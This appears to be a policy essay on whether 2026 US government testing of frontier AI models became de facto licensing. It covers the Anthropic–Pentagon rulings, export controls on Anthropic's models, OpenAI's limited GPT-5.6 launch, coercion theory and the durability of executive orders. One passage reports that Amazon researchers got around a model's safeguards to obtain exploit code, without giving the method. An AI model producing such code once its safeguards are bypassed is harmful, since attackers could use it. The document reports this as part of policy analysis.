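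A company may have no government decision to challenge in court. After officials negotiated with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". He may well have meant it, but a company that hopes to launch another model in a few months also has good reason not to antagonise the people who will review it.

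A lawsuit could also take much longer than a 30-day review. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts on March 9, 2026, and waited 171 days for a final judgment from one and 200 days for a ruling from the other. A judge can act faster in an emergency, and the first court temporarily blocked the government's measures after 17 days. To get such an order, Northfield would have to persuade a judge that even a short delay would cause it serious and irreversible harm.

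Officials can't escape review just by acting informally. In Anthropic's case, Hegseth had announced on the social network X that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The government argued that the post had no legal effect, because Hegseth plainly lacked the power to order this. Judge Rita Lin of the California court treated the post as a final action anyway, because Hegseth had demanded immediate compliance and contractors could reasonably fear losing work if they ignored him. Northfield could use this reasoning if an official wrote that it must wait for testing or lose its contracts. It would have far less evidence if the official only hinted at this over the phone.

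### What the export-control exemption removes

People usually challenge federal agencies' decisions in court under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets courts set aside decisions that are poorly reasoned, exceed the agency's powers or break required procedures. Congress exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the 1946 law, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review.

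A developer that faced an export-control letter could not use the ordinary law to demand the kind of scrutiny that Lin applied in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, which did not involve export controls. Lin examined how officials had reached their decision. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the outcome. The officials were supposed to consider less drastic measures, but Lin found no sign that they had. The day after Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

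It could still bring constitutional claims. Lin also ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had failed to give it notice and a chance to respond. Neither ruling depends on the Administrative Procedure Act.

A company might also argue that officials had gone so far outside the statute that its exemption no longer protected them. An article in Lawfare made a similar argument about one of the laws used against Anthropic, saying that its limit on court review of actions "under" the law can't cover actions the law doesn't authorise. The argument is logical but hard to win, because courts generally require a very clear violation. In a 2025 case about nuclear licensing, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass".

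Anthropic argued under *Youngstown* that President Trump lacked the power to order every federal agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected the claim, ruling that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded any constitutional authority, and that exceeding a statute is not by itself a constitutional violation. *Youngstown* is more useful to a company when the president interferes with private business, as Truman did, than when the president tells agencies what to buy.

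### Two rulings on Anthropic

The dispute began when the Pentagon sought contract terms that would let it use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to give way, Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. This split the litigation, because a company can contest a decision under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The challenge to the other designation went to Lin's court in California.

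| | California district court, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military purchasing | The 2018 supply-chain law |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does it cover open refusal of contract terms? | No, it concerns covert, hostile acts | Yes, good intentions make no difference |
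| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful because of urgency; any breach of the statute was harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the two-judge majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic said it couldn't switch off a model the military was already using. The majority replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

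The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, a disagreement that the wording of the laws does not explain. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that they acted because Anthropic had rejected an essential contract term. The record contains evidence for both. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, but Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen.

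Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, criticised Judge Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable, but the military could have addressed much of it by switching suppliers. Lin accepted that it was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change.

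For model testing, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters more than whether the military uses Claude. Every AI developer shapes its next model through training, so if that creates a supply-chain risk, any developer that sells to the Pentagon could face the same designation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat itself. Those demands could include early access to unreleased models. The law only lets officials exclude products from government supply chains, so they couldn't use it to stop a public launch. But Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The threat of losing that much could easily persuade a company to agree to testing that is voluntary only in name.

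Neither ruling is likely to be final. A week after Lin's decision, Michael said that Anthropic remained a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, so he was not necessarily defying the court. In the California case, the government had already appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington.

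On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse wrote on November 20 that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court reverses this ruling too, developers that sell to the military have to plan for the broader reading of the law.

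## When a voluntary request becomes a requirement

A company takes part in testing voluntarily if it could refuse without officials depriving it of something it is entitled to. A developer that turns CAISI down misses out on free advice from the government's testers, but it was never entitled to that advice. If officials responded by telling other businesses to stop dealing with the developer, they would be taking away something it had a right to keep.

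### Offers, warnings and threats

Philosophers usually approach this problem through the idea of coercion. In Robert Nozick's 1969 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, one person coerces another by credibly announcing a bad consequence for an action, so that the other avoids the action partly to escape the consequence. Offers have much the same form, since a travel agent also announces that a customer who doesn't pay will get no holiday. A threat differs from an offer in how refusal compares with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise be in. Refusing an armed robber leaves someone worse off than that baseline, while refusing the travel agent does not.

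The right baseline isn't always obvious. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a man and one day proposes to skip the beating if the man does a task. This is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to treat him. Most people would say that the owner coerces him.

AI developers could face a much milder version of this problem. If officials routinely delayed every powerful model, offering a company an earlier release in return for testing would start to look like a favour. But no federal law requires a company to get permission before launching a model in the United States, so judged against the law, the offer would still be pressure.

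The philosopher Alan Wertheimer also used a moral baseline, but added a second condition. Under his test, a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. If officials threatened to drop Northfield's chief executive from the guest list for a White House dinner, the threat would be petty, but it wouldn't be coercive because Northfield could easily refuse their request.

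Officials can also make a threat out of a lawful action. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the example of someone who threatens to report a person's crime to the police unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but it has nothing to do with the trial. Similarly, the Commerce Department has the legal power to restrict exports of a dangerous model. If it restricted one model because the developer had declined a test on another, it would be using that power to get something that no law requires.

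A warning is about a harm that the speaker does not control, as when an official tells Northfield that foreign spies are trying to steal its model. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a bluffed threat is likely to be a worse wrong than a false warning about some other source of harm. Within a government, threats and warnings are harder to separate. A White House adviser who mentions that the Commerce Department might restrict a model may have no say in the decision, but one part of the administration is still telling Northfield what another part could do to it.

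### The Supreme Court's test for informal pressure

Judges have had to draw a similar line. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA accused Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, of pressing them to drop the group because it supported gun rights. According to the complaint, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. She also sent insurers and banks letters on official letterhead that "encouraged" them to review their ties to the NRA. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment.

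The Supreme Court's test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. The threat need not be explicit, and an offer to overlook violations can coerce as effectively as a threat to prosecute them. The Court also relied on its 1963 ruling that a book distributor did not act voluntarily when it complied with a state commission's lists of objectionable titles, even though the commission could only recommend prosecutions.

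*Vullo* is a free-speech case, so it would not help Northfield sue officials just for pressuring it to delay a launch. Northfield would have to show that the officials did so to punish or suppress speech. It would have a better claim if they delayed the launch until the model gave different answers about the president. Still, the Court's list of factors is a sensible way to judge whether a company is really free to refuse a test.

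### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after the president signed the June order. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and others spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. The newspaper Dawn quoted a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

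Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When the government learned of this, White House officials held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that this bypass was specific and less dangerous than one that removed all the model's guardrails.

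The calls did not settle the matter, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

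Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether this was reasonable. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could also produce the exploit code. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's complaint that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic may have been right about the risk and still handled officials badly.

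On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed off. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations on July 9, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had never intended to release Mythos 5 to the public. However, it was now coordinating with the government on which other partners could have the model, even though it no longer needed a license.

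Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the technical reasons for the reversal. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick restricted the model.

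The letter that ended the controls also had conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on Reuters' account of the letter. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for their research.

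Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway. The reported conditions refer to protocols and do not mention testing by name. But Anthropic's cooperation on future models is now backed by a stated legal consequence. This is therefore the clearest documented case of voluntary testing moving closer to a requirement, though for only one company.

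### OpenAI's limited launch

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Lutnick also called Sam Altman to warn OpenAI against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information.

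OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI used milder language, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

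In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". But it also gave a safety reason for a phased release, since the model was a large step up in ability and benchmarks could not capture every way someone might misuse it. It called the limited preview the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the full launch even longer.

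CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company a green light, and the public launch followed on July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth", according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026). He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

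OpenAI was under considerable pressure, judging by the factors in *Vullo*. The White House offices that made the request cannot impose a license, but Lutnick can, and he had done so to a competitor two weeks earlier. If The Decoder's account of the phone call is right, what he said was closer to an instruction than a suggestion. But no public statement shows an official telling OpenAI what would happen if it refused, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

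Outsiders can't know how far fear of export controls influenced OpenAI. That matters on Nozick's account, because a threat coerces someone only if they give in partly because of it. Other philosophers separate the question of whether an attempt was coercive from whether it succeeded. That seems more useful here, since it lets people assess what officials did without guessing what Altman was thinking.

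### Does this amount to licensing?

Commentators began to describe the arrangement as licensing within days of the June 12 letter. Eye on AI's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026) argued on June 17 that the United States had a licensing regime and didn't want to admit it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the most developed version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step created a license, but argues that several steps together amount to de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government approval although no law requires it.

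Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration forced two models off the market, showing every developer that it had the power to do so.

The Center then argues that OpenAI certainly took note of what had happened to Anthropic, and that the controls are an implicit threat to all future frontier models. OpenAI must have noticed, but that does not prove it would otherwise have refused the request, particularly as it gave its own safety reason for a phased release. A former Trump administration official told Fox Business that the president will force a company to make changes if it is slow to address problems. Other developers could easily take that as a threat, although the official no longer speaks for the government.

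The next claim is that officials now control the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing agency would. Officials did influence all three for GPT-5.6. The White House is right that OpenAI needed no legal permission, but the company still held back the full launch for 13 days while officials tested the model. The claim is weaker for the industry as a whole. Two cases in one month are not much evidence of a system, and because the August framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether later launches followed the same pattern.

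The argument's weakest claim is that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch and had not refused a test. The dispute was about a bypass that emerged afterwards and the company's response to it. The episode therefore shows that officials can punish a company that displeases them, but not that they punish companies for declining to be tested.

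This difference affects Northfield's decision. The earlier condition for taking part was c ≤ b + p × m. The risk of export controls adds s × r to the right-hand side, where r is what such a restriction would cost Northfield and s is how much refusing a test raises the chance of one. With the earlier figures and p at 0.1, the right-hand side without the new term is 20 less than c, so Northfield refuses. If a restriction would cost it 400, the new term makes up that 20 even if refusing raises the chance of a restriction by only five percentage points. But if Northfield concludes from Anthropic's experience that cooperation offers no protection, s is zero and Northfield refuses again.

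Defenders of the administration can reply that the danger justified its actions. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials had just learned of a flaw in a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and on June 12 they couldn't be sure how serious it was. On June 30, the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to establish a fair and transparent process.

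But a company's compliance is not voluntary just because the government has a good reason to compel it. Kiener describes a view of coercion in which a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces someone, even though the officer is right to do it. If advanced models are as dangerous as Ratcliffe suggested, the government has a reason to require testing openly.

The June order contains no threat, but Section 5 of the text in the Federal Register preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including export controls. Agencies can therefore use those powers to threaten a company, and the order does not protect the company against this.

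Altman's praise for the process is some evidence that the talks were useful and not merely an exercise of power, but it does not show that OpenAI could have walked away. He had also told staff that the arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model". "De facto licensing" describes the launch of GPT-5.6 fairly well, though it has not yet been shown to describe the whole industry.

### Two rivals with the same test results

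Suppose Northfield and a rival, Southmere, finish new models in the same week. The models get the same score on the classified benchmark, and testers find the same bypass in both. Southmere's chief executive is on good terms with the president, while Northfield's has criticised the president on television. Southmere launches after 30 days. Officials ask Northfield to begin with 20 approved customers, then keep finding reasons to delay a wider launch.

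Very little in the present rules would ensure that officials treat the two companies equally.

| Rule | What it would do for Northfield |
|---|---|
| June 2026 order | It has no equal-treatment clause and no criteria for trusted partners, and Northfield can't enforce it in court |
| Classified benchmark | It may give both models the same score, but no fixed consequence follows from a score |
| Secret framework and CAISI agreements | They may contain fair procedures, but Northfield can't see how officials applied them to Southmere |
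| Export-control law | It lets officials restrict a single company by letter, and most ordinary court review does not apply |
| First Amendment | It bars officials from punishing Northfield for criticism, but Northfield has to show that this was their reason |

The First Amendment is the most useful of these. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Vullo* that officials may not use their power selectively to punish speech. The NRA strengthened its complaint by pointing to other groups with similar insurance policies, which Vullo had allegedly been willing to ignore. Northfield would want to make a similar comparison with Southmere, but Southmere's results are confidential.

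The government might also disfavour Northfield for a reason unrelated to speech. Quartz reported that Altman had confirmed continuing talks with the administration about a possible government equity stake in OpenAI. If the government owned part of Southmere, it would have a financial reason to let Southmere launch first. Northfield might then have no free-speech claim, even if the delay was unfair.

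In June, Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court, got an order, while OpenAI got a request. This difference does not prove favouritism, because Anthropic's models were already on the market while OpenAI's was not, and OpenAI still faced a delay despite its better relations with the administration. Anthropic argued that applying the standard used against Fable across the industry would essentially halt all new launches. Unless the government publishes that standard, nobody outside the government can check whether officials held other companies to it.

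Officials do need some discretion, because two models with the same score can carry different risks. Southmere might protect its model weights better or screen its customers more carefully. Officials could reasonably let it launch sooner on those grounds and record why.

People with quite different politics worry about officials using discretion without giving written reasons. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute said that vague criteria for covered models and trusted partners could allow "weaponization" against companies, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. The Democrats might never find out, even though the decision would fit poorly with the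 order's stated aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

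## How easily an executive order is cancelled or changed

A rule that rests on an executive order is fragile because a president can revoke or rewrite the order and agencies can ignore it. Even if the text never changes, the agencies that carry it out can lose staff, money or direction. These problems don't always occur together. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, but the testing office from that period is still working. The June 2026 order is in force, but the president nearly didn't sign it, and outsiders can't see how agencies are applying it.

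### What revocation does

Presidents are free to revoke, modify or supersede their own executive orders and their predecessors', according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014), and they need nobody's agreement to do so. Congress can repeal an order that rests on powers it delegated, refuse to fund an order, or write one into statute. It seldom steps in; one study the Service cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of orders.

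Some policies therefore switch back and forth with the party in the White House. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they didn't have to join a union. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama each reversed the policy within weeks of taking office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024). Other policies change more gradually. Presidents of both parties have rewritten the instructions on how agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations, but President Clinton's version kept many basic features of President Reagan's.

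Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instruction but does not undo what agencies did under it. An agency that finished a formal regulation usually has to go through another round of public comment to repeal it. Agreements between agencies and companies stay in effect until one side ends them. A new administration that wants to undo what remains has to find each item and decide what to do with it.

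### The first day of a new presidency

President Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023, and it lasted less than 15 months. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes it as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements. The order required developers to report on very large training runs, NIST to write guidance on testing models, agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House budget office to set rules for the government's own use of AI.

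President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where it was 59th on a list of 78 orders and memoranda. The opening section justifies the revocations by criticising diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. AI appears in the rescission order only in the title of the 2023 order. Eight weeks later, the president reported the revocation to Congress in a short letter, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025).

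A second order followed on January 23 (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify actions that might conflict with a policy of "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, but could continue the rest.

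| Work under or alongside the 2023 order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports on large training runs | The duty ended with the order; the Commerce Department had not finished its rule on quarterly reports |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers who train large models | The order's instruction to require them ended; the department had proposed a rule but not completed it |
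| Two budget-office memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI | They stayed in effect, and the budget office had 60 days to revise them |
| The US AI Safety Institute | It continued, and became CAISI in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | They continued, and CAISI later renegotiated them |

The duties on companies disappeared first, partly because the Commerce Department had not finished turning them into regulations, which would have taken the new administration longer to remove. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June 2026 order contains tasks similar to some in the 2023 order, so the government partly restarted work it had cancelled in 2025.

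An order that survives a new president's first day may still be revoked soon after. President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure six days before he left office, and it wasn't among the orders President Trump revoked on January 20. Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, according to the notes to federal law on CustomsMobile.

### The odds of lasting eight years

Most executive orders last much longer than these. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied orders from 1937 to 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last. Presidents had revoked 25% of the orders, according to *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of student notes on Knowt. The notes also report that, at any given time, the risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders issued under divided government, 30% lower for those based on a recent statute and 24% lower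 for those on foreign policy. The risk was higher when an ideological opponent of the original president was in office. Thrower explains the lower risk under divided government by arguing that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which successors find easier to accept.

The 2023 order fits this pattern only partly. President Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which should have lowered the risk of revocation, but a political opponent revoked it at the first opportunity.

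Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended the data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, and rechecked Thrower's work. They report in the supplement that the original data credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. They also found that most of the effects could change direction depending on which other factors the analysis included. A single 1986 order, in which President Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders, accounted for about 23% of all revocations. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust predictor of revocation. Thrower's other effect sizes are therefore better read as rough indications.

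In the corrected data, presidents never revoked 74% of non-ceremonial orders. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the original president's party had controlled Congress.

These rates give a rough estimate of how likely the June 2026 order is to survive the eight years after President Trump's term ends in January 2029. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances of revocation in the first and second presidential terms of that period, the chance of surviving both is (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂).

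| Assumption | First term | Second term | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is typical | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| A president from the other party holds office in both terms | 15.5% | 15.5% | 71% |
| The next president revokes orders at the 2025 rate, and the one after at the typical rate | 64% | 11% | 32% |

The 2025 rate comes from The Washington Times (2026), which reported that President Trump had revoked 104 of President Biden's 162 executive orders within a year. That is 64%, although the newspaper gives 62%. First-year totals were far lower in earlier presidencies. According to *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents alter orders, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017.

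The calculation assumes that the two presidents decide independently and that the risk doesn't fall as an order ages, but the data cover only the first full term after signing. The second row slightly overstates the risk because the 11% average already includes changes of party. The table also leaves out the rest of President Trump's own term, which could matter because presidents had themselves signed about 29% of the orders they revoked, and most revocations came from a president of the same party as the signer.

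The chance that the June order will be revoked probably lies between the extremes. Revocation has become much more common than the long-run average suggests, but voluntary testing has supporters in both parties, unlike many of the orders on the January 2025 list.

Even an executive order that has lasted for decades can be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky cited a Clinton order behind the EPA's work on environmental justice. The order had survived two presidents who opposed that work, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year after their paper appeared.

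### A signing called off three hours before the ceremony

Revocation figures leave out the orders that presidents change without cancelling. *Between Two Fires* found that presidents later altered 50% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31% and changed another 19%, which is more than a quarter of the orders left in force. A president can also rewrite an order just before signing it, as happened with the June 2026 order.

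The White House showed companies a draft late on Tuesday, May 19, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On Wednesday it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in.

President Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). A source gave Axios a simpler reason, that the president "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

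David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had phoned the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. He reportedly told him that some in the industry worried a voluntary review could become de facto licensing and slow American companies down. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, also reports that Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in the lobbying. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it.

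Twelve days later the president signed a new version in private, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). It limited the review before release to trusted partners to 30 days. Accounts of the May draft differ slightly. SiliconANGLE describes a review at least 90 days before release, while others describe a review of up to 90 days. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, see the shorter review as a response to fears of inviting too much federal regulation.

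The May draft already included the sentence disclaiming mandatory licensing, which addressed the objection about licensing before Sacks called. Opponents got a shorter review, but the legal character of the scheme stayed the same.

A shorter review also reduces the number of models testers must examine at once. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each had needed a 90-day review, testers would have had about six to examine at any one time, compared with about two under 30-day reviews. But a shorter review leaves less time to find problems that take months of work to uncover.

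### Policy by phone call

The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the best-known analysis of the cancelled signing, published in Lawfare, that the draft order was about as mild as a serious response to frontier AI could be. It was voluntary, mostly concerned the government's own defenses, and ruled out licensing. They conclude that if a few phone calls could stop even this draft, voluntary testing had become the most this administration would accept, when it should have been the minimum.

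They accept that the order had drawbacks, including delay for companies that take part and the risk that officials would favour some firms. But they think having no order is worse, even for opponents of regulation. Officials would still get access to models, but through private, case-by-case arrangements. If a model caused a serious cyberattack, a White House under pressure would improvise a response, which they call "a recipe for overreach".

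Frazier and Rozenshtein's larger complaint is that the administration had no reliable way to settle disagreements like the one over this order, so the result depended on who reached the president last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's faction reportedly wanted the order signed. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures aligned with the president's movement had asked for mandatory testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that stability will have to come from Congress.

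They published on May 26, a week before the president signed the revised order. The order's quick return weakens the suggestion that opponents had killed it. Frazier had also proposed a similar testing period with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, so he was defending an idea that was partly his own. But their warning about improvised action held up well. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the signing, so the order did not give officials an orderly way to handle the dispute.

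A president may also have good reasons to listen to late objections, and companies that a rule would burden can know things its drafters missed. The problem in May was that opponents made their case privately, after the invitations had gone out, and supporters had no chance to reply. This may not have been an isolated case. The administration also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

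### Whether agencies carry orders out

An executive order may not achieve what it sets out to do. In the first week of his presidency, Barack Obama ordered steps toward closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but it was still open in 2024.

For the article *'Do This! Do That!' and Nothing Will Happen*, the political scientist Joshua Kennedy tried to measure how often ten agencies responded to executive orders. He counted a response when an agency published a final regulation that cited the order as part of its authority. For orders from 1989 to 2011, the chance of a response was slightly under 2.5%, he wrote in LSE's *Executive orders are not always effective* (2014).

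This measure is very narrow, so it doesn't show that agencies ignore 97% of orders. Kennedy stresses that many orders don't call for any response. The June 2026 order would probably count as a failure on his measure even if agencies did everything in it, because it calls for a benchmark and a framework rather than a regulation. The measure suits the reporting duty in the 2023 order better, and that duty would count as unimplemented.

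*Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* examined how agencies responded to 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Their responses depended on how specific the instruction was and whether the agency had the capacity to comply. Agencies with more independence from the president responded less to orders that the White House had drafted without them.

On these criteria, the testing provisions of the June order should do fairly well, since their instructions are specific and the NSA has the expertise and answers to the president. The framework was reportedly final within two days of the deadline. But agencies can fully comply with the order without deciding what testers should do with a bad result.

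### Why the testing office outlived the order

CAISI is the best evidence that executive action is not always fragile. The office and its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the revocation of the 2023 executive order and a change of party in the White House.

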